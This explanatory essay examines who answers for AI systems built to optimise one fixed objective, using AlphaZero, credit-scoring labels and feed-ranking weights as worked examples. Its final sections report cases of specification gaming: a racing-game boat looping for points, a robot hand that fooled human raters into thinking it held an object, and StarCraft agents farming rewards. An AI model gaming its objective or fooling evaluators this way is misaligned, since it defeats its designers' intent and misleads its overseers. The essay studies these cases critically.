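# Accountability for AI systems built to optimise a single predefined objective

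## What a single predefined objective is, and what accountability means

Engineers build many artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make a single number as large or as small as possible. People choose the number in advance, and the system searches for whatever behaviour improves it. For example, the makers of a chess program set it to win, and it looks for moves that lead to checkmate. A program that ranks the videos in a feed can work the same way to maximise the number of minutes watched.

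The two programs differ in what their objectives leave out. A chess program that gives up its queen to win has hurt nobody, and the opponent agreed to play. A feed that keeps a viewer watching for an extra forty minutes a night may take that time from sleep or homework, and a count of minutes watched measures neither. If the viewer is harmed, somebody has to answer for it, and the program can't. That leaves the people who chose minutes watched as the target and the people who provided the feed to this viewer, who are often different people at different companies. What each of them could have known also matters.

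### Objectives, goals and settings

The number is the system's *objective*. Builders also call it a reward, a score, a loss or a cost, depending on the technique and on whether they want more of it or less. The *intended goal* is what the people who set the objective wanted to achieve. In chess the two are nearly identical, but for a feed they usually differ. A company may want viewers to find the service worth their time but have no way to measure this, so it counts minutes watched instead. Minutes watched is then a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended goal.

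*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes two substitutions in predictive policing, where software forecasts crime so that police can decide where to send patrols. First, the intended goal, on a charitable reading, is to reduce crime, but the objective is to forecast it accurately. Second, since nobody can observe future crimes, developers train the model on past arrests, which track police activity better than they track offences. LaCroix adds that the model cannot distinguish the proxy from the task it approximates. If so, only people can notice the difference, and whoever chooses the proxy has the first opportunity to do so.

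In a *closed setting*, such as a chess game, people know all the rules, all the possible actions and the measure of success, and the system affects nothing outside the setting. In an *open setting*, the system affects people or things that its objective does not count. The same program can be used in either setting. Suppose a tournament organiser compares an ordinary chess engine's preferred moves with a player's moves to decide whether the player cheated. The engine still looks for winning moves, but the player's reputation now depends on its output. Whether a setting is closed or open therefore depends on both the *designer* (the person or organisation that chooses the objective and trains the system) and the *deployer* (who puts the system to use in a particular setting).

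An objective can match its intended goal and still harm the people the system affects. If the video company wanted advertising revenue and maximising minutes watched delivers it, the objective serves the company's goal well, but the viewer still loses sleep. LaCroix distinguishes between the people who create, deploy, use or profit from a system and the people it affects, and expects the most serious mismatches where the two groups are distinct. The groups often overlap, however. A viewer both uses the feed and is affected by it, which is partly why companies can point to high viewing figures as evidence that viewers are content.

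### Russell's standard model

In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the general pattern the "standard model" of AI: "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest" (Russell, 2022). He traces the idea to Aristotle's account of rational action, in which people deliberate about means and take the end as given. Twentieth-century decision theorists made this exact by showing that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some numerical utility. AI researchers applied this definition to machines, which they count as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives.

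A route planner, for example, receives a cost for each step and a test for having arrived, and it finds the lowest-cost sequence of steps that passes the test. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from the rewards that follow its actions, receives a reward function and a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁, r₂ and so on are later rewards, which count for progressively less. In both systems, anything people care about but leave out of the cost or reward has a weight of zero. Russell notes that control theorists, statisticians and economists also work with predefined objectives.

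Russell argues that the model becomes "progressively untenable" once systems leave artificial settings such as a simulated Go board. In his view, it holds only where people can reasonably suppose that they have completely and correctly specified every human objective relevant to what the machine can affect. A system that recommends medical treatments fails this condition, because patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers all have preferences that bear on the choice, and nobody knows them at the start of each case. Greater capability makes the problem worse, since a more capable machine pursues a faulty objective more effectively. Russell would instead have machines remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour.

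This claim is based on argument rather than measurement, and it has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, Russell concludes that the standard model makes a loss of human control "almost inevitable". The weak version is that people who write objectives for open settings will almost always leave something out. The case for accountability rests only on the weak version, which does not depend on any forecast of how capable machines will become.

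Some AI researchers reply that Russell is attacking a position nobody holds. Few of them would claim that one can write down a human goal with certainty. They write an objective because an algorithm needs some specification of success before it can run, and this is as true of search and logic programs as of machine learning. On this view the standard model is a convenience and nobody ever adopted it as a doctrine. That seems right as a description of how the field works, though it leaves the practice where it was: if nearly every algorithm assumes a given specification, "standard" is a fair word for it. (Research on human-robot interaction is something of an exception, since people there have struggled openly with how hard objectives are to write down.)

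The reply also makes accountability harder. An engineer who picks an objective because it was the obvious thing to measure has still made a choice, but may not have discussed it or written it down. LaCroix likewise describes many objectives as ad hoc, with a bias towards whatever is easy to measure. If a court or regulator later asks why the company chose minutes watched, it may find that nobody had a reason.

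### Which systems fit the description

Game-playing systems fit this description best. *Scoring systems* are a much larger group, and they give each person or item a number that is used to make a decision or a ranking. Examples include video feeds, which score each video for each viewer, and software that predicts what a patient will cost an insurer. Public authorities use scoring systems too. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, gives the example of Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where a machine-learning system produces risk scores that help screen child-welfare cases.

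General models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many tasks, so they do not obviously count as single-objective systems. They do count when someone sets them to maximise one score, as a business might by tuning a sales assistant to close as many sales as possible. Developers commonly train such models on human feedback, a method LaCroix criticises for aiming mostly at average preferences, so that a single signal hides real disagreement between people. LaCroix puts the protein-folding model AlphaFold at the other extreme, with a narrow target that scientists can state formally and few people directly affected.

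Legislators have defined the category in similar terms. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) start from the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* quotes a passage saying that an explicit objective may be the optimisation of "some cost function, a probability, or a cumulative reward". The guidelines also allow a system's objectives to differ from its intended purpose. Fox Rothschild's *The European Commission recently issued a formula for identifying Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the objectives are internal to the system while the intended purpose faces outwards, which is close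 to the distinction between objective and intended goal.

The wording "explicit or implicit" has drawn criticism because an earlier definition was plainer. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definition the EU later followed closely, wrote of "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined", and in July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel published a definition that doesn't mention objectives. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that each change makes the developers less visible. The OECD maintains that people can always trace the setting of objectives back to a human, even when the objectives are implicit, though it grants that some systems develop sub-objectives of their own. Salvaggio has a point about what readers will take from the newest text, but a definition of AI mostly determines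 which systems a rule covers, and who must answer for a system is a separate question.

### Accountability as a relationship

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum (*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, 2007). The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An observer can check whether these conditions are met, which makes this definition narrower than the common use of "accountable" as a compliment meaning open or conscientious.

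Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include possible consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because without possible consequences an actor is only supplying information and can stop when it likes. The consequences need not actually follow or be formal penalties. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still secure redress, and losing a career through bad publicity also counts.

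The definition excludes much of what companies and governments present as accountability. If the video company publishes a page about how its ranking works, that is transparency, which can help a forum but is not addressed to any particular one. If the company consults parents before launch, it gathers advice on a decision it has not yet made, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. If a law caps the feed at an hour a day for children, it controls the company without requiring it to explain anything. Every part of the definition is present when the company must answer to a court that can ask why it chose minutes watched, find the answer inadequate and order damages.

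Bovens had European public bodies in mind, and only some of the forums he lists apply fully to a private company. Courts, inspectors and regulators do. The political route, in which civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and parliament to voters, mostly does not, because companies are not elected. Most software engineers have no equivalent of the professional tribunals that judge doctors. Customers and campaign groups can question a company, but Bovens doubts that they always amount to full forums, because they often lack the power to judge and sanction. A viewer can ask a question through a complaint form, but the company has not been held to account unless someone can compel it to reply.

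### Four senses of "responsible"

A forum that asks who was responsible also has to know which sense of "responsible" it means. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses, adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. An invented case shows how different parties can be responsible in different senses. A software firm trains a ranking model to maximise minutes watched and licenses it to a video site. The site turns it on for all users, including teenagers. A fourteen-year-old looks at a few dieting videos, the feed supplies hundreds more, and she becomes ill.

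The first sense is causal. Porter and colleagues require only that a party be *a* cause of the outcome, meaning a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for it. The firm, the site, the people who uploaded the videos and the ranking model could all qualify.

Responsibility in the second sense is the set of tasks and duties attached to a role. Say the site employs a child-safety manager to check what the feed shows to minors. She has that responsibility whether or not anything goes wrong, and she may have it without any power to change the objective. Porter and colleagues would call the role badly assigned in that case, since people should have duties they can practically carry out.

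Blame, the third sense, has stricter conditions. The person must have helped to cause the harm, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. Porter and colleagues think blame is fair only if the person also failed in a moral duty or showed less care than people can expect from one another. In the invented case, the best candidate for blame is the site's head of product, who read an internal warning about dieting videos in the spring and kept the setting because viewing figures were up.

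The fourth sense is *liability*, a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. In negligence, the most common route to compensation in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The head of product's conduct may meet all these conditions, yet the site will probably pay, because the law can make an employer liable for its employees' wrongs. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* (2024), a related paper on safety-critical systems, allows that a party can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the harm. The two positions are consistent if liability requires that somebody caused the harm, but not that the liable party did.

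The first sense applies to the ranking model but the last two cannot, so the model can have a task but no duty. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and Porter and colleagues argue that such systems are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose to act other than they do.

Small changes to the facts can change who is to blame. If the software firm had known that the site's audience was mostly children, some of the blame would shift to the firm. If there had been no warning and nobody could have foreseen the harm, the causes and the roles would stay the same, but there might be nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

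## How game-playing and scoring systems are given their objective

People give a system its objective through a series of smaller decisions, often made by different staff or companies. These decisions differ between a program that plays board games, a lender's model for loan applicants and a feed that ranks posts.

### A game player: AlphaZero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the program's simple objective. When a game ends, the program records +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and it learns to choose moves that maximise the expected value of this score.

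The rules of chess determine who wins, but not how much a draw is worth. AlphaZero's designers scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, which made a certain draw exactly as good as an even gamble between winning and losing. A risky line of play that wins 45% of the time and loses 55% has an expected value of −0.1, so AlphaZero would choose a certain draw over it. If a draw were worth −0.5, it would choose the risky line. The halfway value matches the way chess tournaments award points, and few players would object to it. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, didn't need this decision because it played only Go and was designed on the assumption that every game ends in a win or a loss.

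AlphaZero learns by self-play, playing both sides of every game, and uses no human games. Its neural network takes a board position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move, written **p**, and a value v, which estimates the game's final outcome, z. The network's parameters are random at the start, so neither output is useful yet.

Before each move, the program runs a search to improve on the network's first guess by trying out continuations from the current position. At each step of a continuation, the search favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to high values so far. The designers set it to try 800 continuations per move during training. The search returns **π**, a new set of move probabilities based on how often it visited each move. The program picks its move from **π** and repeats the process until the game ends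 and the rules determine z.

The designers then adjust the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a training loss:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

- **Value error, (z − v)².** This penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If the network valued a position at 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. If the player won, it is only 0.16.
- **Move error, −πᵀ log p.** This is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. Say the search split its visits 70 to 30 between two moves. A network that gave them 20% and 80% incurs an error of about 1.19, and one that gave them 70% and 30% incurs 0.61, the lowest possible.
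- **Parameter penalty, c‖θ‖².** This adds up the squares of the parameters and multiplies the sum by a constant c, which discourages the network from fitting its training games with extreme values.

The adjusted network guides the search in later games, which produce better training examples, and the cycle repeats. For chess, this training ran for 44 million games over about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips.

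AlphaZero has two numbers that an engineer might call its objective. The outcome z represents what DeepMind wanted, which was for the program to win. The loss l is a means to that end. The designers' choice of c, or of equal weights for the value error and the move error, affects how well the program learns but not what counts as a win.

Silver and colleagues claim that AlphaZero received no knowledge of the games except their rules, but their short list of exceptions includes a choice about the objective. They stopped chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length, based on typical game length, and scored them as draws. A player with a winning position that needed too many moves to convert would therefore score 0. This can hardly have affected the results, but it means that AlphaZero trained on a slightly different game from standard chess.

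*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, but used the same architecture and loss for all three and changed little besides the rules and the encoding of the board. To apply such a method to a new game, a team needs little more than a rule for deciding who won.

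### A scoring system: choosing whom to lend to

Lenders must decide for themselves what counts as a successful loan, whereas the rules of chess define a win. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses the term *problem formulation* for turning a practical need, such as a bank's need to select borrowers, into a prediction task. This involves deciding whom to score, what to predict about them and which inputs to use. The lender also needs a loss function for training the model and a score threshold for deciding on applications.

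Suppose a small lender decides to score everyone who applies through its website. It knows how loans turned out only for past borrowers, so it trains a model on them and then applies it to a wider group, including the kinds of applicant it has always refused. By choosing to score everyone, the lender has already limited how far anyone can trust the scores.

The lender must next choose the *label*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* that creditors who choose "default", an obvious candidate, still have to decide how many months of missed payments count as one. Employers who want to predict the "best" salesperson have a wider choice, between sales figures, customers' enjoyment and how well the applicant works with others. The label is often a proxy, as when a US health-care system predicted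 patients' costs to find those who needed extra care.

In the invented example below, three people each ask to borrow £1,000 for a year, and the lender can fund two loans. Ana would pay £50 in interest, Ben £70 and Chloe, at the lender's highest rate, £200. When borrowers miss a payment, some catch up and some never repay, and the lender loses £300 on average. The expected profit on a loan is the chance of paying on time multiplied by the interest, minus the chance of missing a payment multiplied by £300. Ben has a 90% chance of paying on time, so the expected profit on his loan is 0.9 × £70 − 0.1 × £300 = £33.

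| Applicant | Chance of missing a payment | Expected profit | Expected profit if a missed payment counts as £0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | £43 | £49 |
| Ben | 10% | £33 | £63 |
| Chloe | 20% | £100 | £160 |

If the label is "missed a payment", the lender ranks Ana first, Ben second and Chloe third, and refuses Chloe. Changing the label to "profit to the lender" makes the lender rank the same three applicants with Chloe first and Ana second, and refuse Ben.

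The last column shows the effect of a shortcut. *Private Information, Credit Risk and Graph Structure in P2P Lending Networks* (2018) used a profit label equal to principal times interest for a good loan and zero for a default, because the researchers lacked data on collateral and on what lenders recovered after a default. If a missed payment counts as a default, the same rule ranks the invented applicants with Chloe first, Ben second and Ana last. The lender now refuses Ana, its safest applicant, because of a choice about defaults that a data scientist might regard as a technical detail.

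Lending data show the same split between safety and profit. *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) compared loans by whether they defaulted and by their rate of return, and found that some defaulted loans had returned more than loans repaid in full. The two measures usually agree, but neither can replace the other, and neither shows whether the loan left the borrower better off. If a borrower pays on time, her loan gets the same labels whether she was glad of the money or struggled for a year to repay it.

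More data will not correct a bad label. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that a model with more data only becomes better at capturing the flawed target. The model can also pass an accuracy test despite the bad label, because the test normally uses the same label as the training.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured how much the label matters compared with the choice of model. In a task with a fixed number of places, they looked for people who would gain or lose a place if one model replaced another that was almost as accurate, then let the label vary as well. On a health-care dataset, changing the label could alter the selections considerably more than switching between nearly equivalent models for the same label. The size of the effect may differ in lending, but the result suggests that a reviewer who checks only whether the lender picked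 the most accurate model may miss the choice of label, which can matter more.

### The loss and the threshold

For a yes-or-no label such as "missed a payment", data scientists commonly use *log loss*. Let y be 1 if a past borrower missed a payment and 0 if not, and let q be the model's predicted probability of a missed payment. The loss for that borrower is

−[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

If the borrower missed a payment and the model had predicted 90%, the log loss is about 0.11. If it had predicted 10%, the loss is 2.30, so log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over all past borrowers. Among similar borrowers of whom 20% missed a payment, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts 20%, so log loss suits a lender that wants usable probabilities.

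However, log loss penalises a wrong prediction about a £500 loan as heavily as the same mistake about a £50,000 loan, unless someone weights the loans by amount. It also doesn't measure the harm of refusing an applicant who would have repaid. A lender that predicts profit needs a different loss because the label is an amount rather than a yes or a no. This is often the squared difference between predicted and actual profit.

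The model's scores don't yet determine who gets a loan. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a lender predicts each applicant's probability of repaying and accepts those above a cut-off. In the invented example, the model predicts the risk of a missed payment instead, so the lender accepts applicants below a chosen limit. A limit of 15% admits Ana and Ben, while a limit of 5% admits only Ana. Ben's score is 10% in both cases, so whether he gets a loan depends on the limit, which someone can change without retraining the model.

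A lender can set the limit at its break-even point. For Ben, £70 of interest against a £300 loss gives a break-even risk of 70/370, or about 19%. For Chloe, it is 200/500, or 40%. A lender that refuses Chloe at a limit of 15% is turning down a loan it expects to be profitable, perhaps because its managers dislike the risk or have decided not to lend at her rate. A manager could explain either reason to Chloe, but the model can't provide either.

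### How a company arrived at its label

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) is an unusually close field study of who makes these decisions. One of the researchers worked for six months on the data science team of a large US company. The study follows a project at a subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, then sold those details to dealers.

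CarCorp's project manager wanted better "quality" leads, so that dealers would keep buying them. The business team defined a good lead for a dealer as a person whom that dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their approval decisions, and the data scientists said they had too few records to predict them. Attention moved to credit scores. CarCorp had these for only about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges, because US law barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without the person's consent.

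The credit score ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped, which made them awkward to use as labels. Business analysts suggested dividing them at 500, because existing market analysis and, to some extent, word of mouth indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval. The data scientist could then merge most of the ranges into two groups, and the project became an attempt to predict whether a person's score was above 500. The range from 476 to 525 still straddled the line, and the models did little better than chance on those leads. The company eventually halted the project.

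At CarCorp, "quality" came to mean a score above 500 without anyone deciding that it should. The project manager, the analysts and the data scientists each made a reasonable adjustment to the others' work, and the law and the dealers' silence ruled out some of the alternatives. By the end, one analyst was explaining the failure as a problem of separating low credit scores from slightly higher ones, without mentioning the original goal.

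The project never reached customers, but if the model had worked, people with scores below 500 might have had fewer offers of finance, partly because of a figure that staff had picked up by word of mouth. Passi and Barocas report similar dynamics in other projects at the company, though it is unclear how typical these are of other firms. Their account fits Russell's standard model awkwardly because, although people did define the objective, they did so gradually and partly to suit the data they had.

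### A ranking system: adding up predictions

A social media feed combines several scoring models. One predicts whether a user will click on a post, another whether the user will comment, and another how long the user will watch. Each has its own label and loss, and the platform then needs a rule for turning the predictions into a single order. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) calls this rule the *value model*. It is supposed to capture some mixture of value to the user, the content provider, the platform and society. On most platforms it is mainly a weighted sum of predicted interactions:

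score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × expected minutes of viewing

Here P means predicted probability, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that people at the platform choose. The system scores each post and puts the highest first. Suppose w₁ is 1, w₃ is 0.2, and the system is ranking three invented posts for a user.

| Post | P(click) | P(comment) | Expected minutes | Score with w₂ = 2 | Score with w₂ = 10 |
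|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe video | 0.30 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Political argument | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Friend's photo | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

With a comment weight of 2, the recipe comes first, the argument second and the photo third. Raising the weight to 10 puts the argument first, the photo second and the recipe last. The predictions are the same in both cases and nobody has retrained a model. The argument overtakes the recipe at a weight of about 3.3, and the photo overtakes the recipe at about 6.7.

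The weights work as exchange rates. At a comment weight of 2, one expected comment is worth as much as ten minutes of viewing, and at a weight of 10 it is worth fifty minutes. The platform has to choose a figure, though few people would claim to know the right one.

Twitter, now X, published the weights in its ranking formula in 2023. This was the first time a major social media platform had released such a formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a third-party guide to the code, lists a weight of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. These figures are historical, and X released new ranking code in January 2026. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to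 PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

Weighted sums are also used outside feeds. Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that many tools in criminal justice and human services combine predictions of several outcomes, from further arrests to mental health and housing. A public authority that uses such a tool also accepts someone's judgement of how much each outcome should count, such as how many points to assign to a night without housing.

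### Who makes each choice, and who writes it down

Six choices recur in these systems, although AlphaZero needs no threshold and a simple lending model may have no weights to set. Companies divide the work differently, and a lender that builds its own model is both designer and deployer. The usual division is close to the layers of human intent in Hilbert (2026), *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, and is roughly as follows.

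| Choice | Example | Who normally makes it | What usually survives in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Maximise expected game outcome, or total engagement | The designer's managers set the aim and its engineers write the formula | The formula, in code |
| Label | "Missed a payment" or "profit" | Managers, analysts and data scientists, often by negotiation | The final definition, but seldom the alternatives |
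| Data | Past borrowers' records | Data scientists, within what the company holds and the law allows | Sources and database queries, but seldom the reasons for leaving data out |
| Weights | One comment counts as much as ten clicks | Product managers and engineers at the platform | Current values and perhaps earlier ones |
| Threshold | Refuse anyone above 15% risk | The deployer's managers, or the designer through a default setting | The number, but often not where it came from |
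| Place of use | All users, or adults only | The deployer, within any limits in the designer's licence | A contract, a launch decision or a setting |

Companies keep better records of the numbers in an objective than of the reasons for choosing them. The software can't run without a loss, a weight or a threshold, so the current value is somewhere in the code or its settings, and a company that keeps old versions can usually find out who changed it and when. The software will run without an explanation of why the comment weight is 10, so engineers can leave it out.

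AlphaZero's objective is among the better documented. Silver and colleagues published the outcome values, the loss function and the treatment of very long games. The peer-reviewed paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, also names the four people who designed the algorithm. Scientific journals expect researchers to disclose such details, but lenders face no similar expectation for their credit models. Passi and Barocas drew on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes from the wider study to reconstruct how "quality" came to mean a credit score at CarCorp.

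Publishing the code provides only some of the missing information. Outsiders could see how much a reply counted in Twitter's formula, but the Knight First Amendment Institute found that the code left out much of what they wanted to know, including effects that only Twitter could have measured, by running experiments. Options that nobody raised leave no record, so if Ben's lender never discussed predicting whether a loan would help the borrower, Ben has no decision to challenge.

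## Why fixed objectives work in closed settings

Players who lose to AlphaZero don't ask why DeepMind chose winning as its objective, because winning is the goal of chess. Chess has other properties that make a fixed objective effective and safe, and they are easiest to see by comparing chess with tasks that lack them.

### What chess provides

In chess, the measure is the goal itself, because the rules define a win and DeepMind wanted wins. Wins also come often enough to learn from. By contrast, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes the game NetHack, in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that a learning program would almost never receive a reward. Researchers therefore often train on the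 game's running score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. A chess program that plays against itself avoids the problem of rare rewards, because one side wins every game that isn't a draw.

The rules of chess settle which moves are legal in every position, so a program has no unwritten customs to break. Most tasks do depend on such customs. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter, which could push things under tables or into the wrong cupboards.

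A computer can simulate chess exactly, and with so little computation that AlphaZero could play millions of training games. Each was a real game of chess, so a move that won in training would also win in a match. A strategy learned in an approximate simulation may fail outside it. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the shooting game Doom, then trained a player inside the imitation. In some runs, as Dharna and colleagues recount, the player moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, a strategy that would fail in the real game.

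Errors in training waste only computing time. AlphaZero played badly at first, which harmed nobody. This also leaves room for risky strategies. Diplodocus, a program Meta built for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, often played Germany as a naval power and left its western border weak. The program's objective counted only its average result. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that copying this strategy would probably improve his own average. He still wouldn't do it, because he hated the idea of throwing away a game he might have played well.

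Russell argues that people should judge an AI system by the real-world consequences of using it, not by the accuracy of its decisions. In an ordinary game of chess, they would reach the same judgement either way, because the moves affect nobody outside the game.

### A loan score under the same conditions

The lender choosing between Ana, Ben and Chloe in the earlier example meets none of these conditions. Its label, whether a missed payment or profit, is only a proxy. No set of rules covers everything that can happen to Ben over the next year. He may lose his job, fall ill or borrow from someone else.

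The lender also can't replay the year to test a different decision. If it refuses Ben, it never finds out whether he would have repaid. If it accepts him, it waits twelve months for a single result and can't find out how he would have managed with a smaller loan. Its mistakes also do harm. A missed payment costs the lender money, while a wrong refusal might leave Ben without the car he needs to get to work. That would also affect his children and his employer, who don't appear in the lender's data.

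Training a model to score loan applicants looks very much like a closed setting. A data scientist has a fixed file of past loans and an exact loss to minimise. She can quickly try as many versions as she likes and keep the one with the lowest loss on records she set aside for testing. A bad version harms no applicant while it stays on her computer. The setting is no longer closed once a manager uses a cutoff score to refuse applicants, even if the model's code hasn't changed.

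### What the method has achieved in games

In 2017, DeepMind reported a 100-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected that the match conditions, including a fixed minute per move, had handicapped Stockfish. In a peer-reviewed 2018 paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to tournament play, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero also won about 91% of its games against the shogi program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

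The developers of the chess program Stockfish report that version 19 gains up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale of chess strength. A 44-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 56%, which is a large gain for a program that was already far stronger than any person.

In Go, the best human players now accept a head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the program KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points. Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* as saying that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Ten years earlier, Lee Sedol played AlphaGo, an older DeepMind program, without a handicap and won one game out of five.

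Fixed objectives work in closed settings partly because they specify a result and leave the method open. In its second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line from the edge that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who led the project, recalled that professionals thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players have since adopted the idea. Rewarding the program for playing like an expert would have penalised that move. But the same freedom allows methods that the designer would have ruled out if anyone had thought of them.

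### Proofs that a machine can check

Outside games, a machine-checked proof is the nearest thing to a chess result. A mathematician states a theorem in the formal language of a proof assistant, such as Lean, and an AI system proposes a proof in it. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. A designer can set the reward at 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it rejects it. A proof with one faulty step gets 0, however well it reads, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

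A proof assistant's kernel measures exactly whether a proof establishes the formal theorem. A person still has to make sure the formal theorem matches the intended claim. Suppose someone translating a claim about a number *n* accidentally requires *n* to be both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the kernel will correctly accept a proof of any conclusion about it. The kernel also doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting.

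Some of the mathematical manuscripts that the AI company OpenAI published in October 2026 had machine-checked proofs, and others did not. For a checked manuscript, a reader needs to confirm that the formal theorem and its definitions match the claim in the text. This takes expertise, but usually much less time than following the whole proof. For an unchecked manuscript, the reader has to follow every step, and even a careful reader may miss an error. Mathematicians have always published most of their work without formal checking, so its absence doesn't make a result wrong, but it does mean that the available measure is whether an expert found the proof convincing rather than whether the proof is valid.

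A 2017 experiment shows why the substitution matters if someone trains a system on it. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people to compare video clips of its attempts. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Rewarding a system for proofs that convince readers would similarly risk teaching it to write proofs that only look correct.

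### Flawed scores and leaky environments

Even a video game may be less closed than it appears. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race, but they used the game's score as the reward, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed a high score would reflect good racing.

Instead of finishing the race, the trained boat circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. In a hypothetical course with 40 targets worth 10 points each, one clean race would score 400. A boat that hit three targets every six seconds would reach 400 in 80 seconds and could keep scoring, while a boat that finished the race could not.

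This is *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the objective as written while defeating the intended goal. Dharna and colleagues divide it into two overlapping categories. In the first, the score is flawed, as in CoastRunners, and designers generally need to change what they reward. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but a bug or an unstated constraint in the environment lets the system bypass the task, and designers usually need to repair the environment.

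Researchers encountered both problems, a flawed score and a leak, in battle exercises based on the strategy game StarCraft II. The score was flawed because it rewarded programs for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy shields regenerate, so the programs let them recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the fight. The leak appeared in experiments without these intermediate rewards, when the programs moved their units out of the area where they had control. This returned command to the game's built-in computer player, which fought the battle quite well for them.

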